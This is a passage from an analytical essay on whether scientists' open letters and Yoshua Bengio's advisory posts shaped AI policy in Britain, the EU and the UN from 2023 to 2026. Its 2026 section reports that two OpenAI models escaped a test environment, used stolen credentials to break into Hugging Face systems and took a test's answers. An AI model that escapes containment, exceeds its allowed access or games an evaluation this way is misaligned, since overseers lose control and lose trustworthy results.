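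The announcement mentions no competition and no other candidates. Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, later used the phrase "when I commissioned Professor Bengio" in a UK government press release. Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) reproduces a minister's list of direct ministerial appointments, which ministers can make without an open competition. The list includes Bengio, for 26 days a year from January 2025 to March 2026, but doesn't explain why he was first chosen in 2023. A civil servant's note comparing candidates would be much better evidence than these documents, especially if it discussed the pause letter as a reason for or against choosing him.

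Yann LeCun, Bengio's fellow Turing Award winner, rejects the warnings, and The Decoder noted that he had not signed the extinction statement. In September 2023 the French government appointed him to a committee that advised it on generative AI. A scientist of Bengio's standing could therefore get an official post that autumn without having signed, which supports the view that scientists got these posts because they were already eminent. His appointment fits equally well with governments choosing advisers whose views suited their plans. Britain chose a scientist who worried about the dangers of frontier AI when it was preparing a summit on them, and France chose LeCun when it wanted to build up its own AI industry.

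Britain changed government in July 2024, and the new government announced that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025 (UK government, 2025). This counts somewhat against the idea that he owed the post to Sunak's personal views, although keeping an established chair is also the easiest option.

### A chair who couldn't recommend anything

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives Bengio, as chair, the final say on the reports' scope, writers and wording. It also requires the reports to be neutral on policy and to make no recommendations.

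Other governments take part through an Expert Advisory Panel, to which each country at the summit could nominate one person. Canada chose its chief science adviser, Mona Nemer, and Brazil chose a computer science professor. The nominees comment on drafts but can't outvote the chair, who decides if they fail to agree. Those who still object can have their views printed in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* says that panel members will also "share and promote the findings" in their own countries. Open letters have no such arrangement, so this is one way the chair's post could have influence that the statements could not.

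An interim report came out in May 2024 and the first full one in January 2025. Two shorter updates followed that autumn. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second full report in February, with guidance from more than 100 experts and nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, is much more cautious than the statements. The pause letter called for governments to step in at once if the laboratories wouldn't stop. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people exposed to serious harm. Loss of control over AI takes up eight of the 52 pages on risks, which also cover fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological weapons, unreliable systems, jobs and human autonomy. According to the report, AI progress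 up to 2030 could slow down, continue at its present pace or speed up dramatically.

The 2026 report overlaps most with the *Science* paper, which called for requirements that take effect when AI reaches set levels of capability. The report covers "if-then" commitments, which work in a similar way, and counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but it does not ask governments to require these practices. An official could find plenty of scientific backing in it for taking AI risk seriously, but none for a pause or a ban.

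The team also includes people who disagree with the statements. The chair appoints the senior advisers, and the 24 for 2026 include Hinton, Russell and Yao, who signed some or all of the statements. Another is Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who did not sign the extinction statement and that same week co-wrote an essay questioning whether extinction should be an urgent priority. His frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor is one of the report's writers. Narayanan had the same formal advisory role as Hinton, so people did not need to sign to advise on the text. If critics like these contributed to the report's caution, then some of the influence that people attribute to the signatories' posts belongs to non-signatories.

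Bengio's government appointment did not keep him quiet. While he was still a ministerial appointee, he signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025, which urges governments to agree on enforceable international limits on AI by the end of 2026. A month later he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. As a signatory, he could make demands that he could not make as chair. An official who says that "Bengio's work" was persuasive may therefore mean either the Safety Report he chaired or the statements he signed. The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, for example, quoted the Safety Report three times.

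### The EU's code and the UN's panel

British ministers picked Bengio directly. Other bodies used more open procedures and also chose him.

| Post | Who chose Bengio | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, International AI Safety Report | British ministers | November 2023 |
| One of 13 chairs and vice-chairs, EU code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office, after inviting applications | September 2024 |
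| Member, UN scientific panel on AI | The Secretary-General and General Assembly, after an open call | February 2026 |
| Co-chair, UN scientific panel on AI | The panel's 40 members | March 2026 |
| Member, EU scientific panel on general-purpose AI | The European Commission | June 2026 |

The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide that helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Euronews (2024) reported that experts had until 25 August 2024 to apply to lead the drafting. Those selected included the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and Bengio, who chaired the group on technical measures against risk. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that the 13 experts had input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties.

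This post gave Bengio a more direct part in policy than the Safety Report did, because the chairs wrote commitments for companies to follow. His effect is still hard to isolate. The AI Act had already settled the code's main subjects, including a list of systemic risks and ways to assess and reduce them. The companies also had access to the drafting, and an opinion article in Euronews (2024) predicted that they would dominate it because the AI Office had invited them to extra workshops. Successive drafts might show that his group introduced a measure from the *Science* paper and kept it despite the companies' objections, but even that wouldn't show that he became chair because of a statement.

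The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had the most open selection. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied in September and October 2025. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them for their expertise and for a balance of disciplines, regions and sexes, and also considered governments' nominations. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. On 3 March the members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Like the Safety Report's writers, the panel assesses evidence and does not prescribe policy. The UN has no right to review the panel's findings.

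Both co-chairs, Ressa and Bengio, had signed the red lines call, and they are the only panel members among the signatories featured on the campaign's page. Ressa's Nobel and Bengio's Turing Award could explain both their place on that page and their election, since the campaign features its most famous supporters and fame also helps people win elections. The overlap therefore doesn't show that they were rewarded for signing.

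The red lines call can't have led to the panel, because the General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, a month before the call. A UN advisory body had proposed such a panel in 2024. Bengio co-sponsored an earlier text, the Manhattan Declaration, which he and 20 other researchers and policy experts signed in New York on 22 September 2024, according to Mila. It concerned shared scientific understanding of AI, but it probably came too late to shape the Global Digital Compact, the agreement that the panel helps to carry out, because UN members adopted the compact that same month.

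Bengio may have brought one idea from the Safety Report to the UN panel. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that policymakers need evidence, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear. This is close to the "evidence dilemma" described in the Safety Report five months earlier. The similarity is only modest evidence of his influence, because the British scholar David Collingridge described much the same difficulty with new technologies in 1980.

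Bengio was chosen through such different procedures that he is unlikely to have owed every post to one government's wish for a sympathetic adviser. His eminence is a simpler explanation. But the appointments were not independent. The British government cited his UN role when it appointed him, and by the time he applied to the UN, he could list a British and a European post. If a statement helped him get the first post, it could have indirectly helped him get the others.

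### Epistemic communities

In 1992 the political scientist Peter Haas offered a theory of how experts in posts like these gain influence. He defined an "epistemic community" as a network of professionals with recognised competence in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical policy aim. A profession such as economics is not an epistemic community, because its members often want different things.

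In Haas's account, governments facing a new and complicated problem may not know what their choices will lead to, or even where their own interests lie, so they turn to experts. The experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, where they influence how officials define the problem and which solutions they consider. If members of the same community advise several governments, those governments' policies tend to converge. Haas had developed the idea by studying the Mediterranean. He argued that ecologists and marine scientists inside national administrations there led their governments to stricter pollution controls.

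AI researchers as a whole don't fit the definition. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, acknowledges that their views differ widely on many subjects. He considers the Safety Report the best available synthesis of evidence for AI policy, but argues that the field has no established way of forming a consensus. The interviewed signatories of the pause letter also described very different fears and remedies. A smaller group might qualify, since some of the same people work on the Safety Report and sit on official panels. Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf are senior advisers to the report and members of the UN panel. The European Commission lists Bengio on its scientific panel together with Maksym Andriushchenko and Fredrik Heintz, who also worked on the 2026 report. But overlapping membership doesn't show that they share a policy aim, and the report's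 inclusion of Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that its team doesn't.

The main objection to Haas's theory is that governments choose which experts to hear. Officials can appoint worried scientists if they already want to regulate, or unworried ones if they don't. Either way, the advice will match the policy even though the experts didn't change it. California's governor, for instance, chose the leaders of the working group that advised the state on frontier AI.

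Governments treat these appointments as political. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the United States insisted on a vote on the UN panel and called it an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Ukraine abstained because of Russia's nominee, who manages part of a state-owned bank.

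Haas's defenders can answer that the objection assumes officials know what they want. A minister who has never thought about frontier AI has no firm view to match an adviser to, and may choose the most famous scientist available. That scientist can then influence the minister's decisions, including on questions the minister didn't foresee. If Haas is right, we should see officials change their position after the appointment, at least sometimes in a direction they had resisted. If selection explains the agreement, we should see their position stay the same and advisers who become inconvenient lose their posts.

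Bengio's first British appointment is hard to classify. Sunak had already decided to hold a summit on AI safety, so he needed no persuading that the subject mattered. It's less clear that he had a settled view on what the science showed or what should follow from it.

Excluding governments from choosing experts would make the experts' influence easier to detect but might also reduce it. Bommasani attributes part of the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in selecting its experts. Governments nominate scientists, and an expert bureau then picks the authors. Officials are more likely to trust a report when they helped choose its authors, but their involvement also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the report changed their minds.

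### The small group that international organisations cite

Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025), in *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, measured how far a few scientists dominate the research that intergovernmental organisations use. They took policy documents by bodies such as the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization from the Overton database. They linked these documents to the scientists who wrote 230,737 papers that the documents cited between 2015 and 2023, and divided the papers into 23 fields.

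Within each field, they split the credit for each cited paper equally among its authors, so each of four co-authors got a quarter. They then ranked the authors by total credit and counted down until the top group accounted for 30% of the cited papers. They called this group policy-influential scientists. It made up less than 5% of the cited authors in every field, including 0.62% (258 people) in climate modelling and 3.5% in data science and AI. The leading authors in data science and AI had no clear core of people who published together.

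Past policy citations strongly predicted new ones. Policy documents cited only 0.71% of all papers published since 2015, but a paper's chance of being cited rose above 10% if any of its authors already had eight or more papers cited in policy documents. Organisations usually cited the influential group's work sooner, and on average 1.73 times as many organisations cited each of its papers.

Some of these influential scientists also had advisory roles, and 97 of the 258 leading climate modellers had written for IPCC reports. To check whether the influential scientists were just working on more useful subjects, the researchers paired their climate papers with papers on very similar topics, published within a year by entirely different teams. Across 2,450 pairs, policy documents cited 50.1% of the influential scientists' papers and 28.1% of the others.

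Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap, but their design can't establish that. They identified the influential scientists by counting their policy citations, so part of the gap follows from the definition. Papers on the same subject can also differ in quality, data or journal reputation. The IPCC is one of the organisations in the study, and scientists who write its reports can cite their own work. Scientists may be cited more because they hold a post, or get a post because they are cited, or good research may lead to both.

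The study is also about research papers, so it can't show whether signing an open letter helps a scientist join the influential group. It can't show whether the cited papers changed any policy either. The researchers acknowledge that citation data leave out informal conversations and the politics of choosing advisers.

The UN's open call allows a better test. Researchers could count how often policy documents cited the 40 people appointed in 2026, before and after their appointment, and do the same for applicants of similar standing whom the Secretary-General didn't recommend. If the two groups had similar citation records until February 2026 and then diverged, the post would be the most likely reason. Researchers could also check which applicants had signed one of the statements before applying, to see whether signatories were more likely to be selected than equally eminent people who hadn't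 signed.

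## Timing: what the order of events can show

On 20 May 2024, the journal *Science* published the final version of the consensus paper by Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues. The next day, ministers from the EU's member states gave the AI Act their final approval. The Act contains some things the researchers had asked for, but the published paper can't be the reason, because negotiators had agreed on the substance of the Act in December 2023. By May, the ministers could do little except accept or reject it.

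This mistake is easy to make because anyone can look up when a statement came out and when a government announced a policy. It matters more when officials could first have learned what the scientists wanted and when they could last have changed the outcome, but those dates are harder to find. If the last chance to change the outcome came before officials could have heard of the proposal, the proposal didn't cause the outcome. The October 2023 version of the *Science* paper could have influenced the Act, though it came late in the negotiations.

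Showing that a statement came before a policy proves very little, because many other things also came before the policy. In Van Evera's terms, this is a hoop test, which a false claim can easily pass. The test is still worth applying carefully, because several popular claims about 2023 fail it when checked against the right dates.

### The spring of 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
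| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March | Date on the pause letter, which the press is reporting by 29 March |
| 29 March | The British government publishes a white paper on AI regulation |
| 17 April | Twelve members of the European Parliament respond to the pause letter |
| 24 April | Britain announces £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models |
| 11 May | Two committees of the European Parliament approve their version of the AI Act |
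| 19–21 May | G7 leaders discuss AI in Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety releases the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Britain announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 14 June | The full European Parliament adopts its version of the AI Act |

Some of these acts must have been in preparation long before the events they followed. The British white paper set out what *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* describes as a light, sector-led approach meant to support innovation. It came out on the day Fortune was reporting on the pause letter, and a white paper takes much longer than a day to write. So its approach doesn't show that the British government had considered the scientists' warning and rejected it.

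The response of 17 April is the most useful document in the sequence because officials who were drafting a law wrote it within weeks of the pause letter and explicitly mentioned the letter. Twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) signed it, including Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act. They said they shared some of the letter's concerns and accepted what they called its core message, that powerful AI needed "significant political attention", but disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements". They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and asked Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit.

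This response would probably not have existed in this form without the pause letter, but the letter's effect was small. The members accepted the part of the letter that almost anyone could accept and ignored the request for a pause. They said the arrival of powerful AI and the public's access to it had made them "pause and reflect", and did not cite the scientists as a reason. They were also working to a deadline. Techzine's *European MEPs call for summit to control rapidly evolving AI* reported that the committee debating the Act hoped to reach a common position by 26 April. SiliconANGLE's *European lawmakers call for tighter controls on powerful general-purpose AI* (2023) noted that a separate group of AI experts had just asked the EU to widen its rules, so two expert appeals had reached the lawmakers at about the same time.

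The exchange also gives some support to Max Tegmark's later claim that he never expected the letter to cause an immediate pause. In April, within weeks of the letter's publication, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post quoted him as saying that a key goal was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation". He was welcoming the lawmakers' reply, however, so he had a reason to stress the goal they had helped him reach.

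### Four versions of the AI Act

The earlier drafts cast doubt on the idea that the pause letter led to the members' promise to regulate foundation models. The EU is a good place to test claims about timing because its institutions publish successive versions of a law, and each version shows what its drafters had decided by a given date.

| Version | When its drafters settled it | Rules for general-purpose AI | Statements already public |
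|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | No specific rules, since duties depend on what a system is for | None |
| Council's position | November 2022, with ministers' approval on 6 December | General-purpose systems that people could put to high-risk uses must meet high-risk requirements, after the Commission specifies how | None |
| Parliament's position | May 2023, with the full vote on 14 June | Developers of foundation models must assess and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and register their models | Pause letter (the extinction statement came out between the two votes) |
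| Final act | Political agreement in December 2023 | Basic duties for all general-purpose models, and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk" | Pause letter, extinction statement, first version of the *Science* paper |

The Commission's proposal treated AI much like other products. A system for sorting job applications had to meet strict requirements because of its purpose, but it was unclear how to apply this approach to a model with no particular purpose. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states, added general-purpose AI to its version of the law. Its ambassadors approved the text on 18 November, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. So neither the statements nor ChatGPT can explain why the EU first decided to bring general-purpose AI into the law.

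Parliament's rules for foundation models are a less clear-cut case. Euractiv reported on 14 March 2023 that Tudorache and Benifei had circulated a draft with significant obligations for developers of general-purpose AI. The pause letter is dated eight days later, so it can't have given them the idea, but it might have made the obligations stricter or won over reluctant colleagues before the committee vote on 11 May. To find out, one would compare each obligation in the March draft with the May text and ask the negotiators why they made each change.

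The extinction statement came out too late to shape the text the committees approved in May. Although the full Parliament voted only 15 days after the statement, the rules for foundation models it voted on were already in that text. The statement is also very unlikely to have affected the result, since the Act passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

The rules on systemic risk, by contrast, appeared only after the statements. Under the final act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Parliament's version had no such category and applied its duties to every foundation model, so the final act is stricter for the most capable models and milder for many others.

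The Act's concern with the most capable models would fit with scientists having influenced the negotiators, and the dates allow this, but they also allow several other explanations. Between June and December 2023, the G7 agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI, Biden signed an executive order with a computing threshold of its own, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley declaration. The preamble to the final Act attributes its list of risks, including loss of control and models that copy themselves, to "international approaches", which suggests the drafters had these government documents in mind. Scientists may have influenced those documents, and so influenced the Act indirectly. In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, so the outcome was uncertain until very late. A scientist who changed one negotiator's mind that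 month could have had more effect than any public statement, and nobody could tell from the published texts.

### Eight days in early summer

Britain announced its summit on 7 June, eight days after the extinction statement. The same day, the legal scholar Sanchez-Graells wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (2023) that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action. In October, ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) mentioned the announcement directly alongside the statement and described policymakers in June as panicked.

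How strongly the eight-day gap suggests that the statement prompted the summit depends on what else determined the date of the announcement. If Britain was going to announce a summit between May and July whatever the scientists did, and every day was equally likely, there was about a 9% chance that the announcement would come in the eight days after the statement. If the statement prompted the summit, the chance might be 30%. With these figures, someone who thought there was a 25% probability that the statement prompted the summit before considering the timing would raise it to 53%.

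But not every day was equally likely. Sunak was visiting Washington that week, and a government with something to announce about world leadership in AI would naturally save it for the White House. Officials don't normally arrange such a visit in a week. If the trip gave Britain a 50% chance of announcing in those eight days without the statement, and a 60% chance with it, the timing raises the probability only from 25% to 29%. (All these numbers are invented, but the visit was real and matters more than any of them.)

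Official papers show that British policy had begun to change before the extinction statement. In April, Sunak's government funded a taskforce to speed up Britain's own AI capability, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. A month later the emphasis was on danger. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that on 24 May Sunak and the three company heads discussed risks ranging "from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak also told them that AI safety would increasingly be an international matter and that Britain was well placed to lead the discussion. The meeting took place six days before the extinction statement came out, so the statement's publication can't have started the shift. The pause letter, GPT-4 and the G7 talks all came early enough to have done so.

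Sunak did talk about AI differently after 30 May. The account of the May meeting mentions neither pandemics nor nuclear war. The UK government's announcement of the summit, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that "dozens of leading experts" had compared AI's risks to both the week before. City A.M.'s *Sunak in DC* reports that Sunak made the comparison too, attributed it to AI's "creators themselves", and said he wanted to avoid scaremongering. The most natural explanation is that the comparison came from the extinction statement. So there is good evidence that the statement affected how Sunak justified the summit, and much weaker evidence that it affected his decision to hold one.

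Officials gave other reasons for the summit. In the June announcement the government also mentioned the G7, the meeting with the companies and Britain's AI industry. Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that Sunak hoped to establish a global watchdog in London, and that Britain had been absent when American and EU officials met in Sweden to discuss AI rules. After the summit, members of Parliament questioned Matt Clifford, who had helped to organise it as Sunak's representative. According to the transcript, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), Clifford said the timing was due to the next generation of models. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much as GPT-4, and said nobody could predict what they would be able to do. He did not mention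 any statement by scientists. His answer is a good explanation of why the summit was held before the end of 2023, but a weaker one of why Sunak became interested in the subject.

### Influence before publication

The best argument that the extinction statement affected the decision comes from an account that seems to have its dates wrong. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak asked the three company heads at the May meeting why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also invited them to the summit. TIME attributes the question to two people with knowledge of the meeting. But the meeting took place on 24 May, and the declaration wasn't published until 30 May.

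Sunak may have seen the statement before its release. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, and the three men's names were on the list when it came out, so they could well have signed before they reached Downing Street. Alternatively, the two sources, speaking well over a year later, may have merged the meeting with a later conversation, as people often do with events a few days apart.

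Neither possibility supports the claim that the *publication* of the statement led to the summit. If the account is accurate, Sunak was already inviting guests six days before publication. If the sources merged two conversations, he may also have made the invitation in the later one, and we can't tell from the account when he decided. A dated invitation or a briefing note for the 24 May meeting could settle this.

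Signatories can also persuade officials without mentioning a statement. New Statesman (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Hassabis signed the extinction statement. If the briefing convinced Sunak, a signatory influenced him, but the statement may have added nothing. Similarly, a 2021 position paper from the Future of Life Institute urged the EU to cover general-purpose AI, two years before the institute organised the pause letter. The institute may have contributed to the Council's 2022 text, but the letter could not have, because it came later.

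A counterfactual therefore has to specify whether the organisers never published the statement or never wrote it. In the first case, Sunak could still have read an advance copy, so any effect of that copy remains, whereas the second case removes it. The second comparison is more useful to someone deciding whether to organise a statement, because gathering signatures may itself lead powerful people to discuss the subject.

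Influence can also come long after publication. In the comments on *Statement on AI Extinction*, one signatory says that their talks to businesses, charities and government officials almost always include a slide with the full text and selected names. An official who saw that slide in 2025 might act on it in 2026. Anyone who looked for effects only in the weeks around 30 May 2023 would miss such a delayed effect.

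### Why counting mentions doesn't separate the causes

Counting how often officials mentioned extreme AI risk before and after a statement is more systematic than comparing a few dates. Such counts can show that attention rose, but they are much less useful for showing why.

In a hypothetical parliament, members mention AI risk 5 times in January, 10 in February, 20 in March and 40 in April, and a scientists' letter appears at the end of March. Mentions were already doubling every month, so if that trend had continued, they would have reached 40 in April without the letter. Simply comparing April with the average for the earlier months would show a more than threefold increase and credit the letter with all of it. A researcher therefore has to estimate the earlier trend and look for a departure from it. After ChatGPT's release, there were only a few months of data for estimating such a trend.

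Correcting for the trend doesn't separate the effect of the pause letter from that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released 15 days before Fortune reported on the letter. If mentions in April exceeded the trend by 15, all 15 could be due to the model, all 15 to the letter, or some to each. Daily figures would help if legislators reacted within hours, but most have to wait for a debate or a committee meeting, so speeches prompted by GPT-4 and by the letter would fall in the same weeks.

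Counting mentions of two subjects can improve the comparison. GPT-4 should have made politicians talk more about every aspect of AI, while a statement about extinction should mainly have made them talk more about extinction. Suppose mentions of AI and jobs rise from 20 to 60, and mentions of extinction rise from 2 to 18. If the new model alone would have tripled both, it accounts for 6 of the 18 mentions of extinction, which leaves 12 for the statement. But a strikingly capable new model might frighten people about extinction more than it worries them about jobs, in which case some of those 12 mentions would be due to the model.

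The extinction statement is a slightly better subject for such a study than the pause letter, because no release as prominent as GPT-4 came in the same fortnight. But Sam Altman had testified to the US Senate on 16 May, and the G7 and Downing Street meetings followed within days. It would be hard to separate the effects of these events from one another using weekly counts, and harder still to separate them from the effect of the statement.

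### Policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for why so many causes tend to arrive together. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s, and concluded that three processes run largely independently. In the first, people come to see some conditions as problems, often after a crisis or a shocking new figure. In the second, specialists develop and discuss proposals, sometimes for years before anyone wants them. In the third, the political situation changes, with elections, new ministers and shifts in public mood.

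A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives people a chance to push a proposal through. It usually closes quickly, because officials feel they have dealt with the problem, fail and lose interest, or move on to something else. Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who keep a proposal ready and attach it to whatever problem has just caught officials' attention. Some windows are predictable, such as those opened by a budget or the renewal of an expiring law.

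The 2023 sequence fits this description well. ChatGPT and GPT-4 created a problem that politicians could see for themselves. The European Parliament had a bill in committee with a deadline a few weeks away, and Sunak had a White House visit coming up. On this view, the statements may have widened a window that was already open, or helped people who already had a proposal. Either would be a contribution in the sense defined earlier. The content of the proposal would still matter, because a different one might have got through the same window.

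Kingdon's account also explains why good timing can mislead. People who organise open letters are policy entrepreneurs too, and they publish when they think governments will listen. A letter that appears just before a burst of lawmaking may show only that its organisers judged the moment well.

Kingdon also found that academics and other specialists had more influence over which proposals officials considered than over the agenda, meaning which problems officials took seriously. Presidents, legislators and the press had more influence over the agenda. This counts somewhat against Häggström's claim that the pause letter put AI risk on the public agenda. Häggström's defenders could answer that the specialists Kingdon studied mostly worked out of public view, whereas a letter signed by Elon Musk and thousands of scientists reached people through the press.

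Critics object that one can identify a policy window for almost any policy after it has passed. A fair test must also include times when a window seemed open but no policy passed. In the United States in 2023, politicians were alarmed, senators held hearings, and Altman proposed a licensing system, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI. Europe had the same statements and the same models, but it also had a bill already in progress, which may explain more about the two outcomes than anything the scientists wrote.

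### The incidents and letters of 2026

In 2026, AI risks that had been forecast began to occur. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw and used stolen credentials to take the answers to a test they were being given. The employees' petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July.

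The petition can't have prompted the American government's first restrictions, because Nolan reports that the Trump administration had already spent two months limiting the release of frontier models. It had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full launch of another. The breach can't have been the source of the petition's main idea, though it may well have persuaded more people to sign. Nolan notes that Anthropic had already argued in June that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately, and the signatories made almost the same complaint.

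Any estimate of the petition's effect on later American policy would also have to allow for a rival letter. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) dates that letter to 24 July, four days before the petition. Microsoft led it, and 235 companies signed in defence of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI joined the letter, while its chief scientist signed the petition. An official who loosened one rule and tightened another that summer could have been responding to the letter, the petition, both or the breach.

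In September, warnings from two people at Anthropic drew a faster reaction than most open letters do. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced his resignation and said the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed and put the chance at more than 10% within ten years. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reported within days that Senator Mark Kelly wanted Washington to "wake up" and that Representative Anna Paulina Luna had asked for a special session on AI. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks. If that bill already existed, the warnings gave Cruz a reason to mention it but didn't cause his support for it.

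The researchers' message was close to that of the extinction statement, which had far more eminent signatories. The main difference since 2023 was the situation, which now included the breaches and the resignations of other safety researchers. This suggests that events made lawmakers ready to respond. But the Hugging Face breach was weeks old by September, and these lawmakers spoke up just after the warnings, which probably triggered this round of reactions. In Mackie's terms, the events and the warnings may each have been a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient only as a whole. The reactions were also only posts and interviews, which require much less of a politician than passing a law.

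On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate for binding safety standards, citing the summer's incidents "taken together" with whistleblowers' accounts. The letter doesn't mention the 2023 statements or the call to ban superintelligence, although the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety's political arm both signed it. The organisers presumably chose the arguments they thought would persuade senators in 2026, so the omission is only weak evidence about what had persuaded anyone earlier. The Senate was also already working on a framework when they wrote.

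### Two similar proposals, two weeks apart

On 13 October, more than 400 scientists, including Hinton and Bengio, called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems and record failures. Two weeks earlier, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested a "technology stability board" to oversee the testing and release of models, with a system for reporting incidents. Nichols (2026) writes in *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* that the scientists' solution "may already be in the works".

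Solomon can't have taken his idea from the published letter, but he could have heard about the letter while the scientists were preparing it. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, told Nichols that they had drafted it after talking to people in AI and computer security, and nearly 70 of the signatories were Canadian. It is just as possible that Solomon's proposal encouraged the scientists, or that both were responding to the breaches. An international body that records accidents is not an unusual idea, since aviation has had similar arrangements for decades. Knowing when the scientists wrote their first draft and whom Solomon's officials consulted in September would help distinguish between these explanations.

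The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed it. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but agreed on no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts resemble the incident reports the scientists requested in their letter, which came out 27 days before the Call, so the order of events is consistent with the letter having influenced the Call.

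That is weak evidence. Six governments and ten companies would probably need more than 27 days to agree on a text, so the main contents of the Call may well have been in draft before the scientists published their letter. Canada could have brought the idea of incident reporting from Solomon's proposal. The companies had also spent the summer disclosing incidents and had their own reasons to want warnings from one another. The scientists wanted developers to report every security incident that involved a containment failure, and wanted those reports to become public eventually, which goes well beyond sharing alerts about serious cases. The letter could still have strengthened a sentence or persuaded a hesitant government to sign, but a draft of the Call from before 13 October that already included the alerts would show that the published letter did not put them there.

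## Rival causes, and what would have happened anyway

If the dates don't rule out a statement as the cause of a policy, an investigator has to ask what the government would have done without it. People can easily choose the answer that suits them. A campaigner can make scientists' statements look important by imagining a 2023 in which no scientist ever warned about AI, while a sceptic can make them look unimportant by imagining one in which only a single web page is missing. Political scientists have proposed rules that make this harder to do.

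### Rules for imagining a different past

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argued that without an experiment, an investigator can test a causal claim in only two ways, by comparing real cases with and without the supposed cause or by imagining the case at hand without it. Real cases without the scientists' warnings are hard to find, because by the summer of 2023 any government interested in frontier AI had heard them.

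In 1996 Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out six tests for the imagined case. In plain terms, the investigator should:

1. say exactly what changes and which outcome is in question;
2. state the mechanism that links them, relying only on facts that would survive the change;
3. rewrite as little of the known history as possible;
4. respect well-supported theory;
5. respect well-supported statistics;
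6. draw out further implications and check them against real events.

People often call the third test the minimal-rewrite rule. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, connect it to set theory and conclude that counterfactuals are more useful for testing whether a cause was necessary than whether it was sufficient. The method is therefore better suited to testing the claim that there would have been no hearing without the letter than the claim that the letter was enough to get a hearing.

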